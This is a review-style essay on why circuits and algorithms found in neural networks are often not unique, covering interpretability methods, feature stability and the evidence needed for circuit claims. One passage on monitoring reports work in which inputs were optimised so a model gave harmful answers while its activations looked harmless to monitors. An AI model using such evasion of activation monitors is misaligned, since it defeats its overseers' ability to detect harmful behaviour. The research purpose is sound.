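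The training objective is another source of spurious effects. A direction found by DAS often changes the output more than copying the entire hidden state does, even though the state contains that direction. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median DAS score is two to three times that of the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that for small changes the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as +4, −4 and +4 do in the copying network, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

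DAS tends to find such parts because its usual loss keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They suggest reporting the effect of copying the whole state alongside any learned effect. IIA often doesn't show the excess because it measures only which answer wins, not by how much.

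### Rival accounts of group multiplication

Researchers can disagree about which algorithm a network uses, even when the network is tiny and they can inspect every weight. They have disagreed, for example, about networks that receive two elements of a finite group, a and b, and must output their product ab. A finite group is a finite set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the six ways to rearrange three objects.

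In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda explained such networks through representations, which assign each element g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying matrices matches multiplying elements. For three objects, the matrices can be the rotations and reflections of a triangle. On their account, the network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) and scores each candidate c by

score(c) = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹),

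where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the triangle example the right answer scores 2, three wrong answers score 0 and the other two score −1.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on the rearrangements of five and six objects and described a different algorithm, based on cosets. A coset here is a set of rearrangements that have something in common, such as sending object 1 to the same place. With three objects, there are three such cosets, each containing two rearrangements. On this account, neurons encode which cosets a and b belong to, and the network combines this information to find the product.

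The triangle shows why both accounts could seem right. Suppose a neuron's activation is the height of the triangle's first corner after the move g. This height is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), which fits the representation account. It is also the same for any two moves that send that corner to the same place, which fits the coset account. We therefore can't tell from what such a neuron responds to whether the network multiplies matrices.

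*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) combined elements of both. Its central object, the ρ-set, is a finite set of vectors that the matrices ρ(g) only rearrange, like the corners of the triangle. Each vector corresponds to one coset.

They tested the account with compact proofs, which use the explanation to compute a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy without running every input. A wrong or incomplete explanation gives a weak guarantee or saves no time. For rearrangements of five objects, which have 14,400 possible pairs, the proof took about a third of the time needed to check every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

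This showed that the earlier accounts left out structure that matters to the network's performance. It left open what the other 55 per cent of networks do, because a weak guarantee can result from a different algorithm or from a loose proof. Even a strong guarantee does not make an explanation unique, because another explanation might support an equally strong guarantee.

### Does fixing the circuit fix the algorithm?

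Researchers can know a network's full circuit and still be unable to tell which algorithm it implements. The group networks have only one hidden layer, and all their connections are known, yet researchers disagreed about which algorithm they use. In the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues, every weight and connection stays fixed, and only the map between the network and the algorithm varies.

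*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement with an algorithm under matched interventions does not determine where the network represents each variable either. With non-linear maps, the equality variables appeared in all three layers. Even a rotation can give a different location from a circuit analysis. Wu, Geiger and colleagues found a direction for name position in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8, with an IIA of about 70 per cent. But when they trained directions on the outputs of that layer's heads, each head alone scored about 0 per cent. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, both S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, scored under 20 per cent together, and a higher score required the other heads as well.

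The two problems constrain each other. In the copying network, the only small circuit that works runs from the input through h3 to the output, so a map restricted to that circuit cannot use the mixture of h1 and h2. Restricting the map to components whose removal harms task performance would similarly have cast doubt on the carry variable in Llama. Conversely, a researcher who is confident that a model tracks name position could reject any IOI circuit in which swapping that variable does not change the answer.

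Either constraint is only as reliable as the result it starts from. If two sheaves overlap little, restricting the map to one might yield different variables than restricting it to the other.

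## Does non-uniqueness matter, and what reduces it?

Non-identifiability is a recognised open problem, and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of such problems by Sharkey and colleagues. Researchers disagree about how much it matters. Pragmatists want explanations that work, realists want the one true mechanism, and pluralists accept the whole set of adequate circuits as the result.

### Pragmatists, realists and pluralists

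Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic response to their own XOR counts, which is that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do, lets someone control it or helps with a decision, and that several explanations can do this equally well. They trace this view to philosophers of science such as Bas van Fraassen and also find it in Wu, Geiger and colleagues' reply to the charge of an "interpretability illusion": a patch that predicts and controls the output is useful even if it works through a dormant pathway.

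*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses the research strategy that Neel Nanda and others built on this view in 2025. Researchers choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards their final goal, then judge a method by the model's behaviour on those tasks. Barez and colleagues list this "pragmatic interpretability" separately from an "ambitious" programme that aims at complete mechanistic understanding.

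The ambitious programme fits the realist view that understanding a behaviour means knowing the mechanism that produces it. The best argument for realism is that a trained network has fixed weights and performs one definite computation on each prompt. Incompatible explanations describe different internal representations and causal pathways, so they can't all be right about that computation. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that people expect a single explanation partly because they like coherent accounts and definite conclusions, but that preference doesn't justify the expectation.

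Chen, Jin and colleagues are pluralists. They regard each circuit as one of many valid realisations and stress that circuits remain meaningful and causally relevant. Philosophers usually defend pluralism by arguing that explanations can coexist if they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. This defence does not apply to the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues held both the question and the type of simplification fixed.

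A better argument for pluralism comes from the earlier example in which any two of six edges are enough. A researcher who reports only {e, f} has found a working circuit but will wrongly expect the model to fail without it. The description "any two of a to f" covers all 15 circuits and predicts the result of every deletion. A realist could also accept it, because it is a single true description of the network. In such cases, realists and pluralists disagree mainly about whether to call the whole description or each pair a mechanism.

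### Two theories with the same predictions

Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with position x, velocity v and momentum p, the two formulations start from different quantities:

Lagrangian: L = ½mv² − ½kx²

Hamiltonian: H = p²/2m + ½kx²

In Lagrangian mechanics, a mass on a spring follows a path that can be changed slightly without changing, to first order, the total over time of L, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. In Hamiltonian mechanics, its position and momentum change at the rates dx/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −kx. Both lead to m d²x/dt² = −kx, so we cannot use measurements of the spring to choose between them. Philosophers call this contrastive underdetermination.

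Alice's and Bob's readings of the XOR network reduce to the same expression, but most rival circuits don't. Two circuits with equal faithfulness scores usually predict different results when someone deletes an edge that only one of them contains, so further experiments can tell them apart. In the network where nodes A and B both copy the input, for example, intervening on single nodes ruled out both one-node circuits. Méloux and colleagues add that the computational difficulty of interpretability may also impose a limit, because a decisive test could take too much computation to run.

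### Stopping a behaviour while a second circuit remains

Suppose a developer finds a circuit for an unwanted behaviour and disables part of it. In Wang and colleagues' OR gate, disabling C1 changes nothing because C2 still works. In the six-edge example, two edges are enough to produce the behaviour, but the developer has to cut five to stop it. To stop a behaviour, the developer therefore needs to find a blocking set, which contains at least one component from every adequate circuit. Finding one sufficient circuit isn't enough to identify such a set.

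Li and Subramani show how such an edit can fail. They built circuits from features, the activation patterns that a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder picks out. On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, 256 features appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100 per cent. Ablating each prompt's own circuit instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less probable.

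The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. The comparison favours the individual circuits, because each contained roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features across the tasks. Even so, a developer who relied on the shared circuit would not have stopped the behaviour.

Removing an entire circuit has been more effective. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed any one of their 75 circuits, the model failed almost every copying prompt. Removing sheaf A brought IOI accuracy below chance. But an edit this large can damage other abilities, since circuits of heads and MLP blocks are rarely specific to one task. Li and Subramani warn that edits to particular weight matrices may have similar side effects, but they consider their results less relevant to methods that shift activations along a chosen direction.

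Monitoring has a similar weakness, because a monitor that tracks one circuit may miss the same behaviour when another circuit produces it. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues optimised inputs so that a model gave harmful answers while its activations looked harmless, and monitors that read those activations detected almost none of the answers. This evidence is indirect because the monitors did not track circuits, but it shows that one behaviour can accompany very different internal states.

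Uniqueness therefore matters for some uses and not others. One working circuit may be enough for someone who wants to produce a behaviour, but someone who wants to prevent it needs to know about the alternatives. Joshi and colleagues similarly object to a wholly pragmatic approach, arguing that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite edits that stopped working when researchers paraphrased the prompt.

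### What the common remedies achieve

The easiest remedy is better reporting. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to state whether a claim is causal, how they identified the cause and what they assumed. They also ask researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate dormant pathways, and the metric reflects the property of interest.

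None of the ten audited papers had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. The auditors judged that in eight papers, a score such as faithfulness had fully or partly replaced these assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no dedicated sections, but this is weak evidence because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. Better reporting lets readers check whether two studies used the same ablation and metric, and so whether their circuits actually conflict, but it does not reduce the number of acceptable circuits.

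Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. In their copying experiments, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions worked nearly as well as complete circuits. Voting removes much of the noise, but it can fail when parts are redundant. If ACDC visits the six interchangeable edges in random order, each edge survives in a third of the runs, so a majority vote over enough runs discards all six. A vote across prompts can also fail, as it did when Li and Subramani used one to select the 256 dispensable features.

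Tests on changed inputs, including transfer tests, rule out circuits that work only on the prompts used to find them. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* groups prompts by their edge scores and reports that, in Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for three-operand problems also worked on two-operand problems, but the two-operand circuit did not work on three-operand problems. This rules out the two-operand circuit as an account of both kinds of problem, but such a test can't distinguish between two circuits that both generalise.

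Edge Pruning finds more consistent circuits across runs when it is trained to match the model's full output distribution. When Chen, Jin and colleagues trained it only to give the right answer on IOI, 35 edges appeared in every run, about 11 per cent of an average circuit. When they trained it to match the full distribution, 226 edges appeared in every run, about 45 per cent. On docstrings, the share rose from 19 to 46 per cent. As before, some of that consistency probably comes from edges that have little to do with the task.

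Null models such as randomised networks provide a baseline. Li and Subramani use a simpler one, a random set of components outside the circuit with the same size and mix of types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the average was 0.56 with EAP-IG and 0.11 with RelP, so RelP's circuits were only slightly more important than random sets. Researchers can use null models to identify a poor circuit, but not to choose among several circuits that all do better than chance.

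Choosing the simplest circuit would give a unique answer if there were no ties, but a circuit's small size only makes it easier to study and is not evidence that the model uses it. Méloux and colleagues ask why researchers should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and they report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. The three-edge IOI sheaf is another reason for doubt, since it probably uses a head in the opposite way to the intact model.

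### Would different units give more stable circuits?

An attention head or MLP block can do several jobs, so some researchers build circuits from finer units. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as a longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then reconstructs h from it:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a non-linear function, each entry of z is a feature, and training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. These features could be more meaningful than neurons, but they depend on a second training run, which adds another source of variation.

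Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if another autoencoder had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The average feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features recurred either almost always or almost never. Stable features contributed far more to reconstructing the activations and predicting the next token, while unstable ones tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

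The unstable features were not pure noise, since together they covered similar regions of activation space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders often divide the same region in different ways, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. However, the regions have an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space, and even random regions of that size would overlap considerably. The team also pooled features from several runs and built new autoencoders from those that recurred most often. The new autoencoders were more stable and reconstructed the activations nearly as well, so voting does help for features.

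More stable features do not guarantee circuits that are more stable across prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani measured how much of each example's circuit belonged to the shared circuit for its task. The average was 17 per cent for features and 9 per cent for neurons, compared with at least 91 per cent on every task for heads and MLP blocks. Feature circuits were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits but only a tenth of the size.

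A transcoder is a related network that imitates an entire MLP block, using features that are mostly inactive. Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to one output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron in both what activates them and what they write. They call these neuron features. They also trained transcoders with different seeds and counted the features that had a strong match in another run. Their counts imply the following recurrence rates:

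| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features that recurred | Other features that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | about 9% |
| 256,000 | 89% | about 3% |
| 1 million | 91% | about 1% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features recur across seeds. This is slightly too strong. In the largest transcoders, only 1 per cent of other features recur, but there are so many of them that they make up about half of all recurring features. Neuron features are still much more likely to recur. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in attribution graphs for nearly every transcoder tested, and in early layers at most a third. Retraining a transcoder would therefore probably change the early part of a graph more than the late part.

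*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that attribution graphs for a concept share a stable core of features across prompts. From the middle layers on, graphs for adjacent layers overlap by about 0.9. Stability across prompts and layers doesn't show that a newly trained set of features would give the same graph.

Using neurons directly avoids the problem, because the model's own training fixes them. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons, added a small learned correction, and matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did. Neurons did worse at representing narrow concepts, such as particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76 per cent of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Fixed units also do not make the circuit unique. Yavuz found disjoint groups of neurons that could each flip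 the same answer.

Some researchers propose decomposing the model's weights instead of its activations. The post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* suggests this as the next step, because its tests could not distinguish between different sets of edges in circuit 34. It does not test the idea. Weight decompositions would need the same comparison across repeated runs as autoencoders and transcoders before anyone could call them more stable.

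### Which variables can researchers recover?

Causal representation learning starts from a different question. It assumes that hidden variables, such as the topic and sentiment of a text, produce the data, and it asks what evidence would be enough to recover them. Exact recovery is usually too much to ask. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the standard weaker goal:

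Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j))

Each learned variable Z_j corresponds to one true variable Z*, but the order π and scale ψ_j may differ. A still weaker goal is to recover groups of variables without separating the variables within each group.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an autoencoder represents each concept separately. Suppose a text has sentiment s and topic t, both expressed as numbers. An autoencoder could store s and t, or it could store s + t and s − t. It could reconstruct the text equally well from either pair, but only the first pair has a separate number for sentiment.

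Paired examples can settle the choice. If two texts differ only in sentiment, one number changes in the first representation and two change in the second, so a method that minimizes the number of changes will select the first. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which use such pairs and provably recover the varying concepts up to order and scale. The proof depends on how the concepts vary in the data. If sentiment and topic always rise together by the same amount, s − t stays constant and the method will select the wrong representation.

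How much a researcher needs to recover depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right group of variables, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual variable. Méloux and colleagues doubt that real models satisfy the strong assumptions that identifiability may need. Even if every variable were identified, the edges would not be. Identifying the variables could rule out circuits that do not carry the right ones, but two redundant pathways that carry the same variables would both remain candidates.

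### What can a single circuit support?

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder (association, intervention and counterfactuals) to match claims to evidence. Ablation is an intervention, so it supports a claim about what changed on the tested prompts. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. Typical examples describe patching results as "the circuit" for a task.

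They place necessity on the third rung, because it concerns what would have happened on the same prompt without the circuit. This is easier to test in a neural network than in a patient, since a researcher can rerun the prompt with the circuit ablated. The researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed, for example whether to let backup heads respond.

The claims below go from weakest to strongest, and each needs the relevant evidence from the rows above it as well as its own.

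| Claim about a circuit | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These edges suffice under this ablation | A faithfulness score for exactly those edges on new prompts, with the ablation, metric and token positions stated |
| The intact model uses these edges | Damage from ablating them that exceeds the damage from matched random sets, with later components held fixed and then free to respond |
| The model cannot do the task without this circuit | Failure of the complement under several suitable ablations, with controls for general disruption |
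| The circuit explains the task in general | Success on changed wording, content and difficulty, including the worst cases and each subgroup of prompts |
| The circuit is specific to this task | Much less damage to other tasks when the circuit is ablated |
| This is the only adequate circuit | Stated criteria and a proof or exhaustive search; a failed search for alternatives gives weaker support |
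| The circuit carries out this algorithm | Matched interventions on every variable, limits on the allowed maps, and tests on which rival algorithms predict different results |
| This is how the model does it | Evidence that the algorithm runs in the intact model, and either the exclusion of other pathways or an account of how they share the work |
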